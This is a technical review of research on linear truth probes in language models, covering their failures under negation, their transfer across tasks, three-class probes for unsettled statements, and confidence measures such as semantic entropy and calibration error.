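The best-known criticism of truth probes is also based on negation. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) retrained Azaria and Mitchell's classifier and tested it on sentences containing "not". Its accuracy fell by roughly 20%, according to the summary in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025). Marks and Tegmark mention similar problems with CCS. A probe that had found truth should remain accurate on negated sentences, because "not" reverses truth values predictably.

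Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, traced the failure to the presence of two directions. Along the general truth direction, g, true statements differ from false ones in the same way whether or not they contain a negation. Along the polarity-dependent direction, p, the difference reverses when the statement is negated. Moving from false to true therefore means moving along g + p for affirmative statements and along g − p for negated ones. A difference-in-means probe trained on affirmative statements uses w = g + p, so on negated statements its average score for true minus its average score for false is

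(g + p)·(g − p) = |g|² − |p|².

The probe works on negated statements if g is longer than p. If the two are equally long, it cannot separate true from false, and if p is longer, it ranks false statements above true ones.

All three outcomes occur at different layers of one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* estimated how much of the model's truth-related variation each direction explains. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 0.38 and the general one about 0.10. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on affirmative city statements had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each direction explained about 0.33. By the middle layers, the general direction dominated and the probes transferred to negated statements. Marks and Tegmark had seen the same progression in LLaMA-2-13B, where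 the directions for city statements and their negations were opposite in early layers, then perpendicular, then aligned.

The polarity-dependent direction may thus reflect one stage of processing. An early layer could represent only the association between "Paris" and "France", which later layers would then combine with "not".

Bürger and colleagues trained their own classifier on both kinds of statement. They report 94% accuracy on simple statements and on more complex lies that the models themselves told. In an earlier version of the test on lies, their method reached 95%, logistic regression 79% and CCS 73%.

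*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replies to Levinstein and Herrmann that the inconsistency comes from weaker models, not from the probes. Bao and colleagues trained four types of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes transferred on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, on four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B and on all six in its instruction-tuned version. Differences in capability could explain this pattern, but the study probed only one layer per model, which was layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B. The two directions are equally strong at about that depth, so a later layer of the same model might have given better results.

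### Statements that the datasets exclude

The success of truth probes on clean data depends partly on how researchers clean it. Azaria and Mitchell removed 48 scientific facts because at least one of two annotators had questioned them. Marks and Tegmark dropped Spanish words with several good translations and cities that shared a name with another on the list, and they chose facts that their models were very likely to know. They also adapted a collection of statements that people had labelled true, false or neither, keeping only those unanimously labelled true or false. The statements they kept still include "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable", labelled true.

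Servedio and colleagues filtered out facts the model did not seem to have learned. For each fact, they listed all the values that could complete the sentence and ranked the resulting sentences by the probability the model assigned them. They discarded the fact if the true sentence was not near the top. Bao and colleagues used statements that Bürger and colleagues had compiled from earlier truth datasets, and they count unambiguous wording as one requirement of truthfulness.

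These exclusions make sense if the aim is to find out whether a model represents truth at all, because a probe's failure on a fact the model never learned isn't evidence of how the model represents facts it knows. But Marks and Tegmark deliberately exclude ambiguous statements and ones the model is likely to be unsure of, and the other datasets exclude some of them. The resulting accuracies therefore don't show how a probe scores such statements.

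### How far truth directions generalise

Bao and colleagues provide the most favourable evidence. They trained probes on single statements about topics such as cities and chemical symbols. In Llama-3.1-8B, these probes transferred to sentences joined by "and" or "or" and to question answering, including MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The same probes performed near chance in a copy of the model with random weights (AUROC 0.50 to 0.58), so the structure they detect comes from the language model's training.

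However, they set a low standard for successful transfer, counting any AUROC above 0.5. In a practical test, they sampled answers to trivia questions from Llama-3.1-8B, of which 55% were correct, and kept those that a probe scored above 0.5. The probe kept 80% of the answers, and 64% of these were correct. It therefore accepted about 93% of the correct answers, but also about 65% of the wrong ones.

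Azizian and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion from seven question-answering tasks in general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. They trained a linear probe on each task to predict whether the model's answer was correct. Probes transferred between similar tasks, such as two sets of general-knowledge questions, but mostly did not transfer from general knowledge to biology or mathematics. Training on six tasks did not produce a good probe for the seventh, and no weighted sum of the six tasks' separate probe directions matched a probe trained on the seventh task itself. On tasks missing from their training data, probes classified on average 52% of the correct answers and 34% of the wrong ones as correct. The gap was larger in the trivia test by Bao and colleagues, but neither probe would be a reliable filter.

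The title of Azizian and colleagues' paper uses the word "orthogonal", meaning perpendicular, which is too strong for what they measured. They call two directions nearly orthogonal if their cosine similarity is below 0.5, meaning an angle of more than 60 degrees. The hidden states of their main model have 3,584 coordinates, and two random directions in such a space usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so a cosine of 0.3 could still reflect a shared component. Their probes also concern whether the model's own answer is correct, whereas Bao and colleagues mostly labelled statements that the model had read. Whether a model answers correctly depends on how hard the question is for it, and difficulty may affect the hidden states differently in arithmetic and in biology.

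*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* avoids this complication by using only given statements, but still finds that the task matters. Truth was easy to read in early to middle layers for statements about the location of one or two cities. It became readable only in later layers for arithmetic and for statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". The directions for these harder tasks also converged less from layer to layer. Instructing the model to judge whether the statement was correct also changed the directions and could improve transfer among factual tasks.

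Part of this dependence may be unavoidable. Burns and colleagues observe that a truth probe can work only if the model can evaluate a statement and does so while reading it. If a model has not counted the German cities by a given layer, a probe at that layer has no answer to detect. An explicit instruction may help because it prompts the model to work out the answer.

How well truth probes work can depend on the surface form of the input. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (Ichmoukhamedov and Martens, 2025) found that truth directions transfer well between short conversations that end in a lie but poorly to longer ones. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Haller and colleagues (2025) altered the input statements and found truth probes more fragile than earlier studies had suggested.

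More varied training data helps somewhat. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that probes trained on one task transferred poorly, but training on more than 40 datasets improved transfer. They take this as evidence of a single boundary between truth and falsehood that holds across tasks. A weaker conclusion fits all the studies better. Capable models seem to represent the truth of short factual statements along a common direction, at least from the middle layers on, but a probe fitted to a narrow set of such statements also picks up features of their form and subject.

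### Truth representations and beliefs

Levinstein and Herrmann also object that a probe could generalise perfectly and still track a property that merely accompanies truth, such as being commonly believed or easy to verify. Marks and Tegmark concede that their data cannot rule this out, because they chose uncontroversial statements. Such data also cannot show whether a probe tracks whether a statement is true or whether the model treats it as true.

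In a later paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for calling an internal representation a belief. It should be accurate on matters the model can be expected to have learned. It should be coherent, so that, for instance, the probabilities of a statement and its negation add to one. It should be uniform, working the same way across subjects. And the model should use it to produce its output.

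Current truth directions meet these conditions unevenly. Their accuracy is high for simple facts. Their coherence under negation depends on the model and the layer, and the transfer studies cast doubt on their uniformity. The steering experiments are evidence that models use these directions, but the effect of the plausibility direction weakens that evidence.

None of the four conditions requires a model to be certain. A model that assigns 0.5 to both a statement and its negation is coherent, and these may be the best estimates its information supports. The second term of the CCS loss penalises this state, so a low loss requires more than coherence. A probe for beliefs would have to preserve such intermediate values, and it would need to be tested on statements about which the model is uncertain.

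### What a middling truth score can mean

A truth score of 0.5 means only that the hidden state lies on the probe's boundary. This can happen because the model is undecided, but also for other reasons.

One reason a probe may score a statement near the middle is that two components of the score cancel. Suppose a probe is trained on affirmative statements at a layer where the general and polarity-dependent truth directions are equally strong. For negated statements, the two contributions cancel, so both true and false ones score near the middle once the average hidden state is subtracted. The model may still clearly represent whether these statements are true, and a probe trained on both affirmative and negated statements could read this from the same hidden states.

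On fourteen example sentences that Azaria and Mitchell scored with OPT-6.7B, the scores also followed the model's knowledge only loosely. "The world is round and rotates" got only 0.62, although the fact is very familiar. "Kevin Durant is a basketeer" got 0.05, although Azaria and Mitchell count it as true because "basketeer" is a rare word for a basketball player. They suspect that the model had not learned the word. If so, missing knowledge produced a score near 0 rather than a middling one. The best boundary between true and false also varies. On sentences that OPT-6.7B had written, it was near 0.88, so a score of 0.7 favoured "false".

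The averaging in CCS can also make contradiction look like uncertainty. The final probability of "Yes" is the mean of p(x+) and 1 − p(x−). This mean is 0.5 when both p(x+) and p(x−) are 0.5, but also when both are 0.9, where the probe classifies both answers as true, or both are 0.1, where it classifies both as false. Reporting the two probabilities separately would distinguish uncertainty from these contradictions without extra computation.

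A single scale from false to true may also be too simple to describe how a model represents truth. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* trained separate probes for "is true" and "is false", as part of a three-class method, and compared their directions in 16 models. The cosine between the directions would be −1 if truth and falsehood were the two ends of one line, but it was consistently less negative. A statement can therefore score low on both probes, which an ordinary truth probe cannot show with its single score.

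## Statements the model cannot settle: missing knowledge, fiction and missing context

A statement can score low on both a truth probe and a falsehood probe because the model has no information about it. The subject may be missing from the training data, it may exist only in a story, or the answer may depend on a passage that doesn't contain it. Researchers have found hidden-state signals for several of these conditions. It is harder to tell what the signals represent, because statements that a model has no information about usually contain names that were not in its training data.

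### A probe with a third class

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, by Germans Savcisens and Tina Eliassi-Rad, tests a three-class probe on 16 open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters. It defines the classes by probabilities that depend on what a model has learned. A statement φ is true for the model if P(φ) ≥ ζ, false if P(¬φ) ≥ ξ, and neither if both probabilities are below their thresholds. "Neither" therefore describes the model's knowledge and does not imply that the statement lacks a truth value.

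The researchers could not check what each model had seen in training, so they invented names that no model should know. They measured how often short runs of letters follow one another in real names, sampled new names from those frequencies, and discarded any they found in databases or web searches. This left 219 of the 500 invented city names. Each "neither" statement combines two invented names.

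| Dataset | True | False | Neither | A neither statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City Locations | 2,768 | 2,732 | 1,752 | The city of Staakess is located in Marbate |
| Medical Indications | 2,961 | 2,942 | 1,000 | Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia |
| Word Definitions | 2,520 | 2,480 | 3,500 | Kharter is not a synonym of a greging |

The probe is called sAwMIL, for sparse-aware multiple-instance learning. It reads every token instead of only the last one. It treats a statement as a "bag" of hidden states and assumes that only a few of them carry information about truth. To train the probe for "is true", the researchers use true statements as positive bags and all other statements as negative ones. Training has three stages:

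1. The algorithm fits a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that keeps its boundary as far as possible from the examples on either side. Every hidden state in a negative bag should score −1 or less. In a positive bag, nobody knows which token matters, so the algorithm constrains only the average. If one of n tokens deserves +1 and the others −1, the average is (2 − n)/n, which is −0.75 for eight tokens. The bag's average score should be at least that high.
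2. The algorithm scores each hidden state in the positive bags. It labels a state positive if its score is in a chosen top fraction and its token belongs to the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia". It labels all the others negative.
3. It ignores the bags and trains an ordinary SVM on the individual hidden states with their new labels.

The same procedure gives probes for "is false" and "is neither". The researchers then rescale the three scores to z₁, z₂ and z₃ and convert them to probabilities with pₖ = exp(zₖ)/(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃)).

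Conformal prediction is used to decide when the probe should abstain. Each candidate label gets a misfit score, (1 − (p − m))/2, where p is the label's probability and m is the higher of the other two. Suppose the probabilities are 0.7 for true, 0.2 for false and 0.1 for neither. The misfits are 0.25, 0.75 and 0.80. The method compares these with the misfits of the correct labels on a separate calibration set. If 30 of 99 calibration statements have a misfit of at least 0.25, "true" gets (30 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.31, which is above the cutoff of 0.1, so the label stays. If only five have a misfit of at least 0.75, "false" gets 0.06 and is removed. "Neither" is also removed, because its misfit is even higher. The probe gives an answer only if exactly one label remains.

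The remaining labels include the correct one at least 90% of the time on average if new statements resemble the calibration statements. An ambiguous sentence would not resemble them, so the guarantee does not cover it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also want the output to be readable as the model's own degree of support for a statement, but conformal prediction cannot ensure this because its guarantee concerns the labels that researchers assigned.

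### Where two-class probes put invented cities

For comparison, the researchers added conformal prediction to existing two-class probes, calibrating them on true and false statements. A statement counted as neither unless exactly one of the two labels remained. Besides often missing neither statements, the probes could err in opposite directions on two versions of the same model. The two versions of Gemma-2-9B are a striking case:

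| Model and probe | Invented cities labelled true | Labelled false | Labelled neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, difference-in-means | 7% | 66% | 27% |
| Chat model, difference-in-means | 79% | 19% | 2% |
| Base model, Bürger and colleagues' probe | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Chat model, Bürger and colleagues' probe | 98% | 2% | 1% |

On real cities, both probes correctly classified between 85% and 94% of the true statements and of the false statements in both versions. It is more likely that the probes' training data left the position of invented names on the scale to chance than that chat training taught the model that Staakess is in Marbate.

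Three-class probes did much better, including on datasets they were not trained on. The researchers measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and about 0 for guessing. The table shows average results when a probe trained on one dataset classified statements from the other two.

| Training dataset | Difference-in-means | Bürger and colleagues' probe | Three-class SVM | sAwMIL on all statements | sAwMIL without abstentions |
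|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City Locations | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Medical Indications | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Word Definitions | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.86 |

The last column leaves out the statements on which sAwMIL abstained. The three-class SVM reads only the last token and never abstains, so it should be compared with sAwMIL on all statements, where sAwMIL leads by only 0.02 to 0.04. Most of the gain over two-class probes therefore seems to come from training with a third class. sAwMIL's more elaborate algorithm helps mainly when the probe has to read all the tokens without knowing which one completes the claim. There, the SVM's score drops to between 0.24 and 0.40, while sAwMIL's hardly changes.

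The researchers also asked the models directly, with a multiple-choice prompt. Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct chose "neither" for 71% of the statements about invented cities. Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B never chose it, and called 82% of the statements false.

"False" may be a reasonable answer here, although the dataset counts it as a mistake. There are about 200 countries, so a city that a model has never heard of is unlikely to be in any particular one. Ignorance about a subject therefore does not always produce a probability near 0.5. A model with coherent probabilities could be confident that Staakess is not in Marbate without knowing anything about either, and by the paper's thresholds the affirmative statement would then be false for the model and its negation true.

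### Whether "neither" needs another dimension

The threshold definition is compatible with a single scale from false to true. If a model's probabilities are coherent, P(¬φ) = 1 − P(φ), and the three classes are:

- true: P(φ) ≥ ζ
- neither: 1 − ξ < P(φ) < ζ
- false: P(φ) ≤ 1 − ξ

With both thresholds at 0.9, "neither" covers probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9. A statement about the next toss of a fair coin falls in the middle, so the definition includes ordinary uncertainty about familiar things. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad list the equation P(φ) = 1 − P(¬φ) among the flawed assumptions of earlier work, but it is a law of probability and does not describe how hidden states are arranged. A model could still violate the equation, for example by storing evidence for and against a statement separately and having almost none of either for Staakess. Only measurements of the hidden states can show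 whether models do this.

High accuracy on three classes does not show that the hidden states separate them along more than one direction. Suppose that all hidden states lie on one line, with true statements at x = 1, statements labelled "neither" at 0 and false statements at −1. A probe that picks the class with the highest score can use 3x for true, −3x for false and a constant 1 for neither, and it will classify all three points correctly.

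The errors of the two-class probes are better evidence for a further dimension. If statements about invented cities differed from those about real ones only by being halfway between true and false, a good truth probe should have scored them near its boundary. Instead, the probe for Gemma-2-9B's chat version classified most of them as true with high confidence.

The "is true" and "is false" directions are not exact opposites, which also suggests a further dimension. Their effective rank, which estimates how many dimensions they fill, would be 1 if they were opposites and can be at most 2. The paper reports an average of 1.73 for the SVM and 1.93 for sAwMIL. Together, these results make it likely that "neither" statements differ from true and false ones along some other direction.

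Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad draw a further conclusion, that models do not represent truth and falsehood as opposites. This does not follow, because each of their probes also had to exclude the neither statements. Consider a space with one coordinate for truth and one for familiarity. True statements average (1, 3), false ones (−1, 3) and invented ones (0, 0), so truth and falsehood are exact opposites on the first coordinate. With equally large classes, difference-in-means gives

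is true: (1, 3) − (−0.5, 1.5) = (1.5, 1.5)

is false: (−1, 3) − (0.5, 1.5) = (−1.5, 1.5).

These directions are perpendicular. Both include familiarity because it helps each probe reject invented names. A familiarity direction could therefore produce the measured angles even in a model that treats truth and falsehood symmetrically.

### Steering with the "is true" direction

The paper's intervention experiment tests whether the directions affect what the models write. For a prompt such as "The city of Riga is in", the researchers shifted the last hidden state along a probe's direction, once forwards and once backwards. They recorded how each shift changed the log probability of the correct ending, "Latvia", and of random tokens of the same length. They then calculated

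effect = (forward change − backward change for the correct ending) − (the same difference for the random tokens).

Subtracting the second difference removes disturbances that affect all words alike. The researchers scaled the effect by the variation that their statistical model left unexplained, took its absolute value, and pooled the results over 48 combinations of model and dataset. With the stronger of two doses, they found:

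| Direction | Pooled effect | 95% interval | Combinations with a significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| sAwMIL, "is true" | 0.439 | 0.357–0.520 | 41 of 48 |
| Bürger and colleagues' probe | 0.411 | 0.332–0.491 | 40 of 48 |
| Three-class SVM, "is true" | 0.334 | 0.267–0.402 | 34 of 48 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.155 | 0.116–0.193 | 24 of 48 |

The experiment does not show a clear difference between sAwMIL and Bürger and colleagues' probe, since their intervals overlap almost completely. Difference-in-means performed weakly here, but in Marks and Tegmark's experiment it steered the model much better than logistic regression did. However, they measured a different outcome, which was whether the model labelled a complete statement TRUE or FALSE.

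Two features of the design limit what can be concluded from these effects. Taking the absolute value discards the sign, so a direction would count as effective even if moving towards "true" made the correct ending less likely. The test also compares "Latvia" with a random string, which is a much less plausible ending, so a direction that favours plausible text could pass. Comparing "Latvia" with "Estonia" would come closer to isolating truth.

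The researchers never steered with the "is neither" direction. Their results are evidence that models use something related to the "is true" direction, but do not show whether models use the "is neither" signal at all.

### Invented names are also unfamiliar names

The simplest alternative explanation for the third signal is that the probe detects strange words. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) reused the three datasets and measured the average probability that each model gave to the tokens of the main terms, such as place names. In the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, this was 0.236 for true city statements, 0.229 for false ones and 0.022 for invented ones. For word definitions, the values were 0.104, 0.101 and 0.003. The probabilities barely differ between true and false statements but are more than ten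 times lower for invented ones. A probe could therefore identify the neither class without any information about truth.

The training procedure adds to the problem. In its second stage, sAwMIL takes positive examples only from the part of the statement that completes the claim. In every neither statement that part is an invented term, so the "is neither" probe learns from the hidden states of made-up words. The probe's success on new topics does not distinguish between the explanations, since a general signal for strange words should also transfer from invented cities to invented drugs.

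Better controls would vary unfamiliarity and missing knowledge separately. One set of statements could pair real but obscure cities with countries, keeping only the cities whose location a model fails to recall. Another could use familiar words in statements that nobody can settle, such as the claim that an even number of people crossed London Bridge on a certain day in 1750. If the "is neither" probe also recognised these statements, unfamiliar names could not explain that result. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say that their invented statements need further validation as stand-ins for unknown, ambiguous or context-dependent facts.

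### Relabelling fiction as true

A model may know the names in fiction well even though they refer to nothing real. For example, "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" is true in a cartoon series, but the city does not exist. Dies and colleagues collected such statements from books, films and games and labelled them all neither true nor false, even those that are true in the story. In the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, the terms in fictional city statements had an average probability of 0.167, much closer to the average for real cities than to that for invented ones.

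They then tested how a truth probe changes when some neither statements are labelled true. They trained sAwMIL to separate true statements from everything else, then moved one group of neither statements to the "true" side and retrained the probe. They applied both versions to the same held-out true statements. They call it a retraction when the first probe classifies a true statement as true and the second does not, and an expansion when the reverse happens. As a control, they relabelled random vectors with roughly the same statistics as real hidden states.

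An earlier version of the study reported that relabelling unfamiliar statements changed up to 40% of truth judgements, while relabelling fictional ones changed at most 8.2%. The later version, with 21 models, shows a much smaller difference. The table gives retractions as a share of all held-out true statements, pooled across the models.

| Relabelled as true | City Locations | Medical Indications | Word Definitions |
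|---|---|---|---|
| Invented names modelled on real ones | 0.7% | 2.7% | 4.1% |
| Invented names modelled on fictional ones | 0.9% | 2.8% | 4.7% |
| Fictional statements | 2.1% | 1.7% | 4.2% |
| Random vectors | 1.8% | 2.7% | 3.9% |

For cities, the fictional statements caused more retractions than those with invented names. For medicine and word definitions, the random vectors caused about as many retractions as the invented names. If expansions are counted too, invented names modelled on real ones changed slightly more of the word-definition judgements (15.0%) than the fictional statements did (12.3%), but invented names modelled on fictional ones changed fewer (10.5%). These figures give little support to the claim that unfamiliar statements are especially disruptive to a truth probe.

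The choice of probe had a larger effect. With difference-in-means, relabelling random vectors as true led to retractions for 73.3% of the true word definitions. Dies and colleagues attribute this to the probe's dependence on class averages and not to instability in the models. With both difference-in-means and sAwMIL, the language model and its hidden states stay the same, so a "retraction" is a change in the probe and not a belief the model gives up. It can still reveal how groups of statements are arranged in the hidden states.

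A second experiment did change the model's input, by inserting 100 statements from one of the groups before asking whether a statement was true, false or neither. The contrast between invented names and fiction was clearer here. With invented names in the prompt, the median model stopped accepting 51% to 53% of the city statements it had previously called true. With fictional statements, the figure was 27%, or 17% if all of them were true in their stories. For word definitions, the figure was 49% or 67% with invented names, depending on which names they were modelled on, and 34% with fictional statements, or 29% if all of them were true in their stories.

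Unfamiliar text strongly affects the models' answers, but it may not affect their beliefs, because a switch from "true" to "neither" also counts as a retraction. After a hundred sentences like "Dostab is a scencer", a model might reasonably infer that the task concerns a made-up world.

Dies and colleagues also grouped the retracted statements by their hidden states and asked Claude Sonnet 4 to describe each group. Rare concepts appeared in the descriptions for 15 of the 21 models, and ambiguous names for 10. One example is a statement about Lima, Ohio, which shares its name with the capital of Peru. This suggests that ambiguity and unfamiliarity can affect a truth probe in similar ways, but the evidence is weak because Claude's instructions listed ambiguity, rarity and familiarity among the patterns to look for.

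### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders on Gemma 2 models and found some features that respond to known names and others that respond to unknown names. They counted a name as known if the model could correctly recall several facts about it. The features responded this way to different types of names, including those of athletes, films, songs and cities.

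Steering showed that the features affect the model's behaviour. Activating an "unknown" feature made the chat model decline questions about people it had learned about, and activating a "known" feature made it give made-up answers about people it had not. This is stronger causal evidence than *The Trilemma of Truth* offers for its third class, because the steering manipulated the signal for missing knowledge itself.

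These features track whether the model recognises a name, not whether it can settle a particular statement. A model may have learned a lot about Oslo but not how many lamp posts it has, and the false statement "Oslo is in Peru" contains two familiar names. These features also make the alternative explanation of the "is neither" probe more credible, because if models already have a general signal for unknown names, a linear probe trained on invented names could learn to detect it.

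### Questions that a passage does not answer

Missing knowledge need not involve strange words. Some questions in reading-comprehension tests have no answer in the accompanying passage, though both use ordinary language. Such a question is underdetermined relative to the passage even if it is clear, unlike a question with a missing date.

Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, found strong signs that models represent the lack of an answer even when they go on to make one up. The hidden state for the first token of the model's response was often a good indicator of whether the passage contained the answer.

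Unfamiliar names are a less likely explanation here than in the experiments with invented cities. The signal seems to depend on how the question relates to the passage, which is closer to what "underdetermined" means. Simpler cues could still contribute. For instance, unanswerable questions may share fewer words with their passages, and a probe might detect that. The result also does not show that the same signal would appear for a statement without a passage, when the model has only what it learned in training.

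All the probes described so far in this section rely on researchers to decide which statements belong in the third class. CCS needs no labels, but its loss penalises uncertainty. This penalty stops the probe from giving every statement 0.5, so a 2023 extension that detects uncertainty cannot simply drop it. The extension needs another constraint to find a middle group, and without labels, the statements in that group may share something other than uncertainty, such as unfamiliar wording.

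### Errors that look like correct recall

If hidden states mainly reflect whether a model recognises a subject and retrieves something about it, they should fail to reveal errors that come from the same process. *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know* (Cheang et al., 2026) reports this pattern. It divides wrong answers into two kinds, according to whether they draw on what the model has learned about the subject. Naming Sydney as the capital of Australia would be a typical error based on a learned association, while an answer unconnected to Australia would be an error without one.

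When an error drew on learned associations, the model processed the question much as it did when it answered correctly, and the hidden states for these errors overlapped with those for correct answers. Errors that did not draw on such associations formed separate clusters, so a probe could detect them. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states encode patterns of knowledge recall rather than truthfulness.

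A probe trained to separate correct answers from wrong ones can score well while missing confident mistakes, if many of the wrong answers are guesses the model made without any relevant associations. Its accuracy therefore depends on the mix of errors in the test set. A dataset of invented names contains only errors that are easy to detect, because the model has no associations with those names to retrieve.

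The second half goes further than the evidence. If a model has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a probe that reads its beliefs should label the claim true. Overlapping hidden states are then the correct result, because the model has no other information from which a probe could recover the real answer. The overlap is evidence against the model having a representation of truth only if the model has also learned that the capital is Canberra. Researchers could check this by asking the same question in several forms and keeping only the errors where the model answers correctly in another form.

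The best-supported interpretation of the known-entity features is that they represent familiarity, which may also explain much of the "is neither" signal. The overlap that Cheang and colleagues found is consistent with a signal for recall. The unanswerable questions are the strongest evidence for something other than familiarity, since a model can represent that the answer is missing even when every word in the passage is familiar.

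## Uncertainty: measuring a model's confidence from outputs and hidden states

A model can also have some information relevant to a question but not enough to settle it. Researchers measure the resulting uncertainty in several ways, mostly from the model's outputs. They then train probes to predict these measurements from hidden states, so each probe depends on the measure used to train it.

### What each measure takes in and returns

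| Measure | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-token entropy | The model's probabilities for possible answers | Spread of the probabilities, in bits |
| P(True) | A question and one proposed answer | Probability that the answer is true |
| P(IK), for "I know" | A question alone | Probability that the model will answer correctly |
| Stated confidence | A question, an answer and a request for a rating | A number or phrase that the model writes |
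| Semantic entropy | Several sampled answers to one question | Spread of their meanings, in bits |

Answer-token entropy works best for multiple-choice questions, where each answer is a single letter. With free-form answers, it also includes uncertainty about wording. If a model assigns "Paris" and "It's Paris" a probability of 0.5 each, the entropy is 1 bit, even though both answers name the same city.

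Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, introduced P(True) and P(IK). To measure P(True), they show the model a question, an answer it has already produced, and the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", then take the probability it gives to option A. On short-answer tasks, the method worked better when the prompt also included several other answers the model had sampled.

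P(IK) requires training. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were correct, the question appeared in the training set 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". They then added an extra output to the model and trained the whole model to predict the label from the question's last token. Because this training also changed the hidden states, P(IK) is not a probe in the usual sense, and its success does not show that the original hidden states contained the same information. P(IK) could partly reflect how hard a question is for any model, but not entirely, because when the researchers compared two models of similar ability, each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's.

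Stated confidence is the only one of these measures that needs no token probabilities, extra training or repeated sampling. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers ten phrases, from "No chance" for probabilities below 0.1 to "Almost certain" for those above 0.9.

### Semantic entropy in a small example

Semantic entropy removes the effect of wording. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample ten answers to a question and group those with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which a second language model judges. The entropy formula then applies to the groups:

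SE = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c),

where p(c) is the probability of an answer with meaning c. In the simplest version, p(c) is the share of the sampled answers in that group.

Suppose a model gives these ten answers when asked who wrote *Middlemarch*:

| Answer | Times sampled | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| George Eliot | 3 | Eliot |
| It was George Eliot | 2 | Eliot |
| Mary Ann Evans | 1 | Eliot |
| Jane Austen | 2 | Austen |
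| Jane Austen wrote it | 1 | Austen |
| Thomas Hardy | 1 | Hardy |

The groups have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the semantic entropy is

−0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.44 + 0.52 + 0.33 ≈ 1.30 bits.

Treating the six wordings as six different answers would raise the entropy to 2.45 bits, and the extra 1.15 bits would come from phrasing alone. But the result depends on how the answers are grouped. If the second model has not learned that George Eliot was the pen name of Mary Ann Evans, it will put "Mary Ann Evans" in a separate group and the entropy will rise to 1.69 bits. Farquhar and colleagues describe a similar failure, in which their method separated answers that gave a full date from one that gave only the year.

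Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790. The average was 0.691 for entropy over wordings, 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for a classifier trained on hidden states to predict correctness. But semantic entropy detects only errors that vary from sample to sample. If a model names Jane Austen all ten times, the entropy is zero even if the answer is wrong. Entropy can also be high without any error, when a question has several valid answers.

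### Calibration and ranking

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the share of answers that are correct. For example, 80% of the answers with a confidence of 0.8 should be right. Expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the mismatch. Researchers sort N answers into bins by confidence and compute

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and the other two terms are that bin's accuracy and average confidence.

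Suppose a model gives 20 answers. It has a confidence of 0.9 in ten of them, of which seven are correct, and 0.6 in the other ten, of which five are correct. The ECE is

(10/20) × |0.7 − 0.9| + (10/20) × |0.5 − 0.6| = 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15.

The Brier score is calculated without bins. It is the average of (c − z)², where c is the confidence in an answer and z is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better, and a constant confidence of 0.5 always scores 0.25.

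The next table compares the original scores with two alternatives for the same 20 answers, 12 of which are correct. The ECE values use ten bins of equal width.

| Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or 0.6, as above | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 for every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 if correct, 0.95 if wrong | 0.37 | 0.36 | 1.00 |

Giving every answer a confidence of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated, because 60% of the answers are correct, but it doesn't help anyone tell which ones are correct. The scores in the last row separate right from wrong answers perfectly, but someone who read them as probabilities would be almost certain that eight wrong answers were correct.

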